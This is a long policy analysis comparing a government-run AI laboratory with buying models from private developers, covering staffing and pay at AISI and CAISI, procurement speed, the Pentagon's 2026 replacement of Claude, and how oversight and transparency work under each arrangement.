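Glenn Lockwood worked on supercomputers for the US government, as a contractor's employee, before he moved to the AI industry. His main objection to public AI is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a government that invests in expertise to get "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that no such staff exist in AI. He calls the claim absurd, even though he says he believes in the public mission more than most people in big technology companies do.

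He thinks a government needs competitive total pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace that supports its best performers. Until it provides all three, he expects more AI experts to leave government than join. He doesn't think training its own experts will help, because they will notice what they could earn elsewhere. He describes a government that moves at the pace of its slowest thinker and does little about bad employees, who can demoralise a whole team. When Congress failed to pass a budget, his employer kept paying him, a protection that civil servants didn't have.

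AISI is the best evidence against the strong version of this argument. Its pay isn't competitive, yet it hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The engineer in the example accepts a salary about 65% below the private median. Some experts will work for much less when they care about the job.

Lockwood can fairly answer that AISI succeeded by avoiding most of what he complains about, since it has its own pay scale, exceptions from the hiring rules, a clear purpose and technical managers. AISI had to work hard to get its staff, whereas Sitaraman and Pascal's phrase makes them sound like a saving that comes with public ownership. A government can afford such people, but only in limited numbers, because a shared mission reduces the pay they require by only a limited amount, as the theory of motivated staff predicts.

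### American hiring drives

A comparison with CAISI suggests that pay limits explain less than they seem to. AISI's top technical salary of £145,000 is worth about $193,000, almost the same as the ordinary federal ceiling of $195,200, and American agencies can add bonuses. Yet AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, partly because CAISI has to compete with San Francisco employers, while pay in London is lower. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is also about a ninth of AISI's budget, and paying 100 researchers $100,000 each would use all of it.

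CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders as well. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The agency could attract very good people when its mission was settled. In 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, who had run language-model alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety.

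Successive administrations have tried to recruit technologists across government. President Biden's "AI talent surge", which began with an executive order in October 2023, had brought in more than 200 people by July 2024. OPM let agencies hire for technical AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates, a power that lasts until 2028. Then in early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many recently hired federal employees and closed 18F, a team of about 90 that built software for agencies. Job security is one of the few things government can offer that a start-up can't, so those dismissals probably made later recruiting harder.

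In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, with cohorts of 1,000 fellows who serve for one or two years under managers from the private sector. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The America First Policy Institute calls this a success, and it does suggest that many technologists would consider working for the government. An expression of interest isn't a commitment, though, and the total doesn't indicate how many of these people could work on frontier models. The think tank wants Congress to give the programme $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. That is reasonable pay for a software engineer who will help an agency adopt AI, but it wouldn't tempt many people away from training models at OpenAI.

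The staff shortage is therefore partly due to a lack of stable jobs. Lockwood's emphasis on mission and workplace fits the American record well, and his point about pay applies most strongly to the people who train the largest models.

### Testing models and training them

AISI's researchers need to design experiments, break safeguards and judge whether results are meaningful. They can do much of this with the same access as a customer, or on modest-sized open-weight models. In its June 2026 advertisement, AISI listed experience with very large models (about 100 billion parameters or more) as a bonus for engineers, not a requirement.

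Training a frontier model takes other specialists. Some write low-level code to keep the chips busy. Others prepare trillions of words of data, or use small experiments to predict which design will still perform well at a thousand times the scale. Equipment also breaks often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. Engineers with experience of handling faults at this scale are scarce, because only a few organisations have run systems this large, and each wants to keep the engineers it has.

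Lockwood makes a similar point about the national laboratories. He would love to see one of them train a trillion-parameter model until it stopped improving, instead of running a few training steps and writing a paper. The Swiss have since gone part of the way with Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, which shows that a public body can assemble a competent training team. AISI has never had to hire people to develop frontier models, so its success doesn't show that a government could staff a frontier developer.

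Judging by small private teams, a government willing to follow behind the frontier would need hundreds of specialists, rather than the thousands that OpenAI employs. The Chinese company MiniMax reported 385 employees in September 2025. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's staff costs at $48 million for the first nine months of that year, or about $166,000 a year per employee, close to the AISI example. A British ministry couldn't expect to hire the same people for the same money, because living costs and competing offers are lower in China.

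Financially, a government could afford the salaries needed to build frontier AI. Paying 500 researchers and engineers $1.2 million each would cost $600 million a year, or 2% of the $30 billion bill. Higher salaries would be much harder for a testing body to afford. Raising pay for 100 AISI staff from $177,000 to $500,000 would cost $32 million, over a third of AISI's budget.

Paying these engineers would be harder politically than financially. As Lockwood points out, they would have to earn more than the president, whose salary is $400,000. A legislature might accept billions for data centres and still object to those salaries. Laboratories run by contractors have more freedom to set pay.

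### Nationality and security clearance

AISI's non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, but it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. This is a considerable advantage because many researchers in the field work outside the country where they were born.

Vetting requirements reduce the pool of candidates. The AI Security Institute (AISI) strongly prefers its red-team recruits to be eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Its *Careers* page says that this check and the next level, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advertisement is stricter, giving five years as the norm for security clearance. The highest level usually requires ten. AISI limited at least one software job on chemical and biological risks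 to UK nationals with security clearance, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's website.

A researcher who arrives from San Francisco can therefore start attacking chatbots fairly soon but may wait years to work on the most sensitive projects. American rules are stricter, because federal civil-service jobs generally go to US citizens and full clearances require citizenship.

Contracting lets the government benefit from the work of people it could not have hired, an advantage that does not show up in pay comparisons. A developer can use its whole international staff to train a commercial model, then have a small cleared team adapt and install it on a classified network. This advantage disappears if the training data are secret, because everyone who handles the data needs clearance, regardless of employer.

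### Moving between government and industry

Testers who used to work at a developer know where its models are likely to be weak. This is particularly useful to AISI because the companies tell it little about training. However, the knowledge goes out of date, and former employees usually have a duty to keep trade secrets. AISI needs to keep hiring people who have recently left developers, and to accept that some of its own staff will leave to join them.

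Officials may go easy on a company that pays them or might pay them later. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He called the decision "expensive", and Anthropic's value has risen more than 200-fold since early 2023. US rules can force recruits to give up most of their shares in technology companies, and the America First Policy Institute says this is one reason AI experts hesitate to join.

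Others have kept closer ties to industry. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, and took a role at Anthropic. He resigned as chair in September 2026. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safeguards against a conflict of interest had lasted five days and that MPs wanted to know how the arrangement was approved. The chair of the parliamentary committee thought questions remained even after Clifford left, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

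Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies it tests. The committee that reviewed the appointment noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector. This gives the public a reason to wonder whether he or Clifford favoured the company while in office, although none of it shows that they did. That doubt matters because AISI's findings are useful only if people trust them.

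Stricter rules would make recruiting harder. If AISI barred its testers from joining a developer for two years after they left, a 27-year-old researcher would have to count two years of lost private pay as a cost of joining. At the median of $500,000, that is $1 million, more than the pay cut for a three-year tour. A narrower rule that kept testers away from the company they expected to join and made them sell its shares would cost recruits less and still deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest.

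The America First Policy Institute instead proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members could work in government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would bring in people who would never resign from an AI developer. It could work for repairing a benefits system, but an OpenAI employee should not spend that time testing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### Whether AI agents can replace scarce staff

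AI agents could reduce the number of people a government needs. AISI required its June 2026 recruits to be able to build and direct agents and check the agents' work. There seems to be no public estimate of how many positions agents have made unnecessary.

AI agents should reduce the number of staff needed most when the amount of work is fixed. If AISI has to test ten models a year, and agents write the test code and run the experiments, a smaller team can do it. A public laboratory trying to overtake a private one gains much less, because its rival has the same agents and may have better ones that it hasn't released. Agents also raise the value of the few people who can tell a sound result from a plausible mistake, and developers pay the most to keep those people.

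An agency that relies on AI agents would mostly have to get them from the developers it is trying to depend on less. It could instead run open-weight agents, which are somewhat less capable. In testing, an agent built on Claude may overlook the same faults in Claude that Anthropic missed, so AISI would need to check the results with another company's agents or its own staff.

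## Which route is faster?

Contracting is clearly faster for a government that wants a first working system soon. It also makes keeping up with improving models easier, provided that officials approve new models quickly. A government may also need to change course when a supplier fails or refuses a request, and the best evidence on this comes from 2026, when the Pentagon set out to remove Claude from its networks.

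### Buying a first system

Defence ministries buy slowly even by government standards, so their record shows the delays of contracting at close to their worst. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide a typical military purchase into six phases:

1. Officials assess what the armed forces need.
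2. They write the technical requirements.
3. They look for suppliers and invite bids.
4. They evaluate the bids, negotiate and choose a winner.
5. They manage the contract and the delivery.
6. They review the result.

Traditionally, each phase of a purchase ends before the next begins, and the whole process takes years or decades. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. This approach assumes that requirements stay the same throughout, which is a poor assumption for AI. In 2024 the British Ministry of Defence set itself limits of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, but companies replace AI software every few months, so even three years is a long time.

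American officials can shorten the process with Other Transaction agreements, which lie outside the standard procurement rules. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, publishes a short description of a problem instead of a full set of requirements. Companies reply with brief pitches for products they already have. The unit negotiates with the most promising company and aims to sign a prototype agreement within 60 to 90 days. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order more without another round of bidding.

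Goussac and Boulanin describe how the Pentagon used this method for Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months instead of several years. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds, partly because manufacturers couldn't build some of the drones quickly or cheaply enough.

Software needs security approval before government staff can use it. In December 2025, five months after announcing its awards to four AI developers, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work by more than three million people, with Google's Gemini as the only model. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff therefore waited more than 13 months after the awards to use those two on the platform, although the public versions were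 available throughout.

Civilian agencies can be quicker. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offered ChatGPT and Claude to agencies for $1 each for a year. An agency that accepted didn't have to run its own competition.

### Founding a unit and building a computer

AISI shows how fast a government can set up a testing body with the prime minister's backing. In April 2023, Britain announced the taskforce that became AISI, with £100 million in funding. When Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI had about 30 technical staff and had published its first test results, on five unnamed models.

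The table compares AISI with other public and private projects, but their timelines start at different points. For example, xAI's timeline starts when work began at its site, which leaves out earlier planning.

| Project | Who ran it | Starting point | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | British government | Taskforce announcement, April 2023 | First published tests, May 2024 | 13 months |
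| Isambard-AI supercomputer | University of Bristol, with public money | Choice of site, September 2023 | Full machine with 5,448 chips, July 2025 | 22 months |
| Colossus data centre | xAI | Start of work on site, spring 2024 | 100,000 chips, summer 2024 | 122 days |
| Apertus model | Swiss public institutions | Launch of the Swiss AI Initiative, December 2023 | Release, September 2025 | 21 months |
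| R1 model | DeepSeek | Founding of the company, July 2023 | Release, January 2025 | 18 months |
| Grok 3 model | xAI | Announcement of the company, July 2023 | Release, February 2025 | 19 months |

Isambard-AI was built quickly for a public supercomputer, and its first section, with 168 chips, was working by spring 2024. But xAI installed about 18 times as many chips as the full Isambard-AI in less than a fifth of the time. It moved into an empty factory in Memphis and didn't have to hold an open competition for suppliers. It also ran gas turbines for more than a year before the county gave it an air permit, and local residents and environmental groups objected. A ministry could also buy an empty factory, but it would find it harder to run turbines without a permit.

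Working with private partners doesn't guarantee speed. The US Department of Energy announced Lux, the AMD machine at Oak Ridge, in October 2025 and expected it within about six months, but it took about a year. A government that needs computing power quickly would do better to rent chips that are already running.

Government and private times are closer for models than for computers. The Swiss needed only a few months longer than DeepSeek or xAI, but unlike R1 and Grok 3, their model, Apertus, wasn't near the frontier. The companies also had head starts that the table leaves out. DeepSeek inherited chips and researchers from its parent hedge fund, and xAI's founders came from OpenAI, Google and other leading laboratories. A government with similar money and people might reach the frontier in about two years, plus the time its legislature takes to approve the plan.

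Publicly owned projects can move quickly. The Naval Aircraft Factory flew its first flying boat in March 1918, less than eight months after builders broke ground on the plant. The factory was working from an existing Curtiss design during a war, so the nearest AI equivalent is a public laboratory that adapts an open-weight model.

### Keeping up as models improve

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The gaps between each lab's releases range from one month to nearly four, so three months is a reasonable figure for the calculations below.

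American budgets move much more slowly. Agencies start preparing a request about 18 months before the financial year begins, and Congress last passed all its regular spending bills on time in 1996. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap law under which agencies generally can't start new programmes. A public laboratory that realised in spring 2025 that it needed twice as many chips would ask for the money in the budget for the year beginning in October 2026. By then, a private rival would have released about six more models.

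A legislature can reduce the delay by funding the laboratory for several years at a time and letting it move money between purposes. The Pentagon already has a fund like this for AI. But flexible funding doesn't speed up the construction of a computer that takes 22 months to build. While Bristol was building Isambard-AI, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3.

A government that buys from private labs gets each new model without paying for it in advance, but officials have to approve the model before staff can use it. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a target in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to meet that target is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. An unnamed official quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart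 it* (2026) claimed that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days.

If a developer releases a better model every three months and officials approve each one in a month, the model staff use is always between one and four months old. If approval takes a year, it is between 12 and 15 months old, even when officials review several models at once. An open-weight model that is six months behind the frontier but approved in a month would be equivalent to a frontier model seven to ten months old. An agency that is slow to approve the best model could therefore do better with a second-best model that it can approve quickly.

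Testers in a government laboratory can work on a model during training instead of waiting for its release. This saves a few weeks or months, which doesn't make up for a model that is a year behind those of private labs.

A recent model may also come without the tools that make it useful. A US official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the 30-day target covers only part of what users need.

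### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to the order cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was therefore 2 September.

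The Pentagon found another supplier much faster than it could install a replacement for Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic, Scientific American reported. But Palantir had built Claude into Maven, a system that helps the military find and rank targets, and US forces kept using it in their campaign in Iran, according to McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

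On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department was already eight days past its own deadline. Michael said Maven had moved "months ago", which probably means by early July, a little over four months after the president's order. The department doesn't seem to have announced that it finished the remaining 10%, so it is unclear whether it met the new date.

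In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest contractors that they would risk all their Pentagon business unless the software they used for weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic's products by 1 September. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that within a month they learned they could disregard the instruction for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's Mythos. Its senior officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. The 90% figure therefore describes the classified systems that Michael was counting, and the Pentagon's overall dependence on Anthropic lasted longer.

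To replace the model in a system like Maven, engineers have to rewrite instructions that they tuned to the old model, connect the new one to classified data, and check that it does the same tasks at least as well. Officials then have to approve its security. The Pentagon had put only one company's model on its classified systems, so it had to do all this after the quarrel began. Michael called relying on one model a mistake, whoever the supplier was.

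In other ways the Pentagon was lucky. It already had agreements with three rival developers, and Anthropic didn't cut off the service during the work. A supplier that went bankrupt or withdrew overnight could have left Maven without a suitable model for about four months, in the middle of a military campaign. I would allow six or seven months for an orderly replacement and expect an emergency to be worse, though officials would probably accept more risk to shorten it.

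The next replacement should be quicker if the Pentagon follows its strategy. It now tells programme managers to require modular systems with published interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. Michael also wants several models in use at once. He reported that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as an improvement.

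An in-house model would have protected the Pentagon from a company's refusal, but it could still have fallen behind rival models. Michael's argument against a single supplier also applies to a government laboratory, because an agency that used only its own model would face the same months of work if that model failed. The agency might also start that work later, since ministers who had spent billions on a laboratory would be reluctant to admit that a rival's product was better.

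### What the Pentagon gave up for speed

In the January strategy, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting and authorisations to operate. An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to use. Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

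Much of the Pentagon's policy on safe AI isn't in a statute. Its Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and approval by senior officials, but the department wrote that rule itself, and the board could apparently waive it under the strategy's wording. No public list of the board's waivers seems to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether it has waived any rules this important or only redundant paperwork.

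Jessica Tillipman, a professor of procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the strategy gives up oversight for speed. In *Professor* (Kirkland, 2026), she called 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years developing ways to test systems throughout their life cycles. She also objected that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for a waived check. If officials skip a full security review, for example, they could limit the model to unclassified data or monitor it more closely until the review is complete.

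In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, Tillipman adds that the Pentagon is losing the people who would have to decide which checks to keep. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking its procurement workforce while the strategy gives it harder decisions. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46. I find this her most persuasive point, because a department with plenty of expert staff could waive rules with some confidence about the risks.

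The department considers delay the greater danger. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks". The war in Ukraine partly supports his view. Goussac and Boulanin note that an advantage from AI there can disappear within months, as the other side develops countermeasures. Cyber defence is probably an even better example, since attackers can strike while the Pentagon is still deciding whether to approve a model.

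The argument is weaker for other uses, though Hegseth's strategy sets the same 30-day deadline for all of them. For a chatbot that fills in travel forms, a late upgrade or a mistake does little harm. In targeting, a late upgrade may have serious consequences, but an error can kill the wrong people, and nobody can reverse that.

Governments could instead match the checks to how a system will be used. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* points to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for risk categories in advance instead of making officials approve each system separately. Lower-risk systems can then be deployed quickly. The act doesn't cover military systems, but a defence ministry could copy the method.

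Ukraine has kept at least some review while fighting for its survival. Its military units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Suppliers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before selling there, so a unit doesn't have to wait for a review when it buys. Few details of the review are public, and Ukraine has declined to regulate military AI more generally, so the review may not be very demanding.

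Britain is trying to make testing faster. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which puts competing models through the same tests of performance, reliability and security. Once the tests exist, officials can run them on each new model without designing a new evaluation.

*The New Iron Triangle*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability over reliability. But the Pentagon hasn't always been fast. In February, a month after Hegseth set the 30-day target, the department announced that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, but staff couldn't use it until the end of August. More testers might have shortened the wait as much as fewer rules would have. Officials could also begin the 30 days knowing where a model was weak if the Pentagon used the results of CAISI's pre-release tests.

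## Who answers to the public under each arrangement?

In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of the data. A frontier model could search such records for millions of phones at once and list everyone who regularly visits a particular address. The table traces an order for such a search through three arrangements. In the third, an integrator (a company that combines other firms' products into one system) supplies the model.

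| | Government laboratory | Contract with the developer | Contract through an integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can order it | The agency head, through the chain of command | The same | The same |
| Who can refuse it | Staff, if the order is illegal | Also the developer, if its terms or technical controls allow | Also the integrator; the developer mostly through the integrator |
| Who can inspect it | Inspectors general, congressional committees and federal auditors | The same, with limited access to the developer's records | The same, with two companies' records to reach |
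| Who can disclose it | The agency, or a whistleblower through protected channels | Also the developer, within its confidentiality terms | Also the integrator; the developer may not know |
| Who can lose their job | Officials and laboratory staff | Officials; the developer can lose its contract | Officials; either company can lose its contract |

### An order inside a government laboratory

The agency's lawyers would first check the order against the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the agency's own rules. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, a search of Americans' location data needed approval from the general counsel, a compliance office and senior leaders, all of whom worked for the agency that wanted the search.

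An engineer in a government laboratory could refuse an illegal order, because federal law since 2017 has protected most civil servants from punishment for refusing to break a law, rule or regulation. Staff at intelligence agencies have separate, weaker protections, and nobody has a similar right to refuse an order that is lawful but unwise. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for location records held by phone companies, but government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data that anyone can buy. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate didn't take it up. Under the government's reading of the law, an engineer ordered to work with purchased location data would probably have to obey, resign or risk dismissal.

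Inspectors general can investigate their own departments, but the defence secretary can block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or sensitive operations, provided he tells Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Congressional committees are harder to remove, and they can demand testimony and cut a laboratory's budget if the majority wants to.

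### The same order under a contract

Whether an agency builds a model or buys one, the same officials give the orders, and the same inspectors and committees oversee them. Buying adds a developer that might object, but Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that such an objection is a much weaker check than a law.

A contract binds only those who signed it. If OpenAI negotiates a limit on domestic surveillance, that limit doesn't apply to Google's model on the same network. The parties can also change the limit whenever they like, whereas changing a statute takes a vote in Congress. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed theirs within days of their February 2026 deal, after a public backlash, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the new wording on X.

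A developer's rights also depend on how the agency bought the model. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, also by Tillipman, compares the routes. An agency that buys a standard commercial product normally accepts the seller's usage policy. If it orders from the General Services Administration's catalogue, it gets the terms that administration negotiated. A fully negotiated contract gives the agency more room to ask for audit rights or openness, but it takes longer, so officials in a hurry tend to avoid it.

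The Pentagon used Other Transaction agreements for its 2025 awards to four AI developers, so the two sides negotiated the terms themselves. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these agreements cut red tape but are also ideal for sweetheart deals.

If the developer finds out about the location search and thinks it breaches a standard contract, it can file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act and then appeal to a board or a court. It usually has to keep working in the meantime, and in most cases it can win only money. The act doesn't cover Other Transaction agreements, so a developer with one of those has only the dispute procedure it negotiated, if any.

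The Pentagon's lawyers decide whether the search is lawful long before a judge considers it. OpenAI's published limits mostly refer to existing law, which leaves the first interpretation to the government. They also rule out only "intentional" domestic surveillance, and Tillipman warns that that ban may not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

Courts are slow even when the stakes are high. By 10 March Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge overturned one designation in late August, and in September an appeals court upheld another made under a different law. Those cases were about the government's treatment of Anthropic rather than a breach of contract, but a breach case would hardly have been quicker, and a model could finish the location search in an afternoon.

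The developer could terminate the agreement instead. Termination would take the model away from everyone using it for legitimate work, and the agency would still have its list of names. It also might not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

Technical controls may protect people better than any of these clauses, because they work before the harm happens. OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, where OpenAI controls the filters that monitor use. A filter could block the location search. But the agreement allows all lawful uses, and the published terms don't settle whether the Pentagon could demand that OpenAI switch the filter off. If the Pentagon couldn't, a private company would have the kind of power over military operations that the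 Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic.

A contract can still add to public law because it lets OpenAI sue over a breach of the agreement, whereas the company generally can't sue over a stranger's constitutional rights. People whose information is in the data would struggle to sue at all, whoever owns the model. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to.

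### Palantir and the Maven system

Much of the military's use of Claude on classified networks went through Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon's AI office paid for the licences. Palantir software connected users to a language model, which was Claude when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began.

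If an analyst ran the location search through Maven, Anthropic would probably have to complain to Palantir, its direct customer there. Palantir would then have to decide whether to raise another company's usage policy with a client whose Maven contract had a ceiling of more than $1 billion by May 2025. Anthropic also had its own agreement with the Pentagon, but Tillipman points out that such an agreement may not fully determine how the military uses a model it gets through an integrator.

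A private developer may not know how the government uses its tools. A reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he didn't know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

Palantir also owns Maven. Toh and Mullins (2026) object in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers paid to develop the system and the military now licenses it from the company. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The public didn't pay for all of Maven, since it runs on a platform that Palantir also sells to other customers.

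The Pentagon once had alternatives to Palantir. In 2018 the Maven team was also working with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, a non-profit that does most of its research for the government. Palantir's prototype largely won out, according to an account in Lawfare. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reported that in May 2023 the Pentagon published a redacted notice to justify buying the software for $13 million without competition, on the grounds that only Palantir could supply it. For 2027 the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

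Ownership affects how easily a system can be made more accountable. Suppose Congress required Maven to record every search of Americans' data. If the Pentagon owned the software, it could add that feature itself or hire any competent firm to do so. Under a licence, it would probably have to ask Palantir and pay what Palantir charged, and an inspector who wanted to see how the software ranked people might need the company's co-operation. The Pentagon could have bargained for ownership, or for broad rights to the code, while it still had several partners, so Maven is stronger evidence against careless contracts than against contracting itself.

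### What outsiders could find out

The Intercept, a news site, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to see the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The documents show a closer relationship than the official announcements did. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own future products, and they could receive briefings on military operations and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that having companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

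A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for the company to place engineers with military commands. This makes responsibility harder to trace, because an OpenAI employee might set up the search that an analyst runs. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out its entire text. The released xAI and Google documents contain no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

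Government lawyers had trouble establishing which contract terms applied. In September, a Justice Department lawyer confirmed to a reporter that a document containing a disputed clause on how rarely the model should refuse requests was the signed OpenAI contract. Hours later, after the reporter contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government eventually called the document a draft and promised the correct version, without giving a date. OpenAI says it rejected the clause, and a filing error is plausible, but neither party produced the signed contract, so the public had to take their word for it.

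In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified work. On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), who sits on the committee that oversees the Pentagon, asked the defence secretary for the full text of all eight. She said that Congress had asked before and received no details beyond a permission for "lawful operational use". She also asked whether the department used AI on bulk data about US nationals, and whether it bought commercial location data. A single senator can't compel an answer, and Warren's party was in the minority.

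Warren's most important questions were about how officials use the models. Officials would know the answers under any arrangement, and they could withhold them just as easily if a government laboratory built the models.

### Would an in-house laboratory be more open?

Public ownership would remove some of the reasons for secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that one exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtains from others. Another rule, in the U.S. Code, gives five years of protection to information that a company submits when seeking an Other Transaction agreement. Neither rule would normally cover information that a government laboratory produced itself.

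The laboratory could still rely on the exemptions for classified material and internal advice. If it belonged to the National Security Agency, a 1959 law would let it withhold almost anything about its activities. Legislators sometimes exempt a public body from freedom-of-information requests altogether, as the British Parliament did with the research agency ARIA.

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows the danger of relying on public-law oversight alone. Phone companies supplied the records, but the agency ran the programme. A secret court approved it from 2006, and congressional committees received briefings. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal and Congress ended it in 2015, but only after his leak had made it public.

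In-house work has a clearer advantage in auditing. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, demand an agency's records and sue to get them. At a government laboratory, those records would include training logs, test results and arguments about whether to release a model. The main exception is that the Comptroller General can't sue for records about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence.

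Auditors can see much less of a contractor than of a government agency. For ordinary negotiated contracts, the U.S. Code lets them interview employees and examine records that directly concern the contract. It also generally requires Other Transaction agreements for prototypes to give the Comptroller General access to records if they provide for payments of more than $5 million. Companies that had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year are exempt, which could easily include a start-up. Even full access to the contract's records might not reveal the cause of a fault that came from commercial training the developer did before it had a government customer.

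### If the state ran the only project

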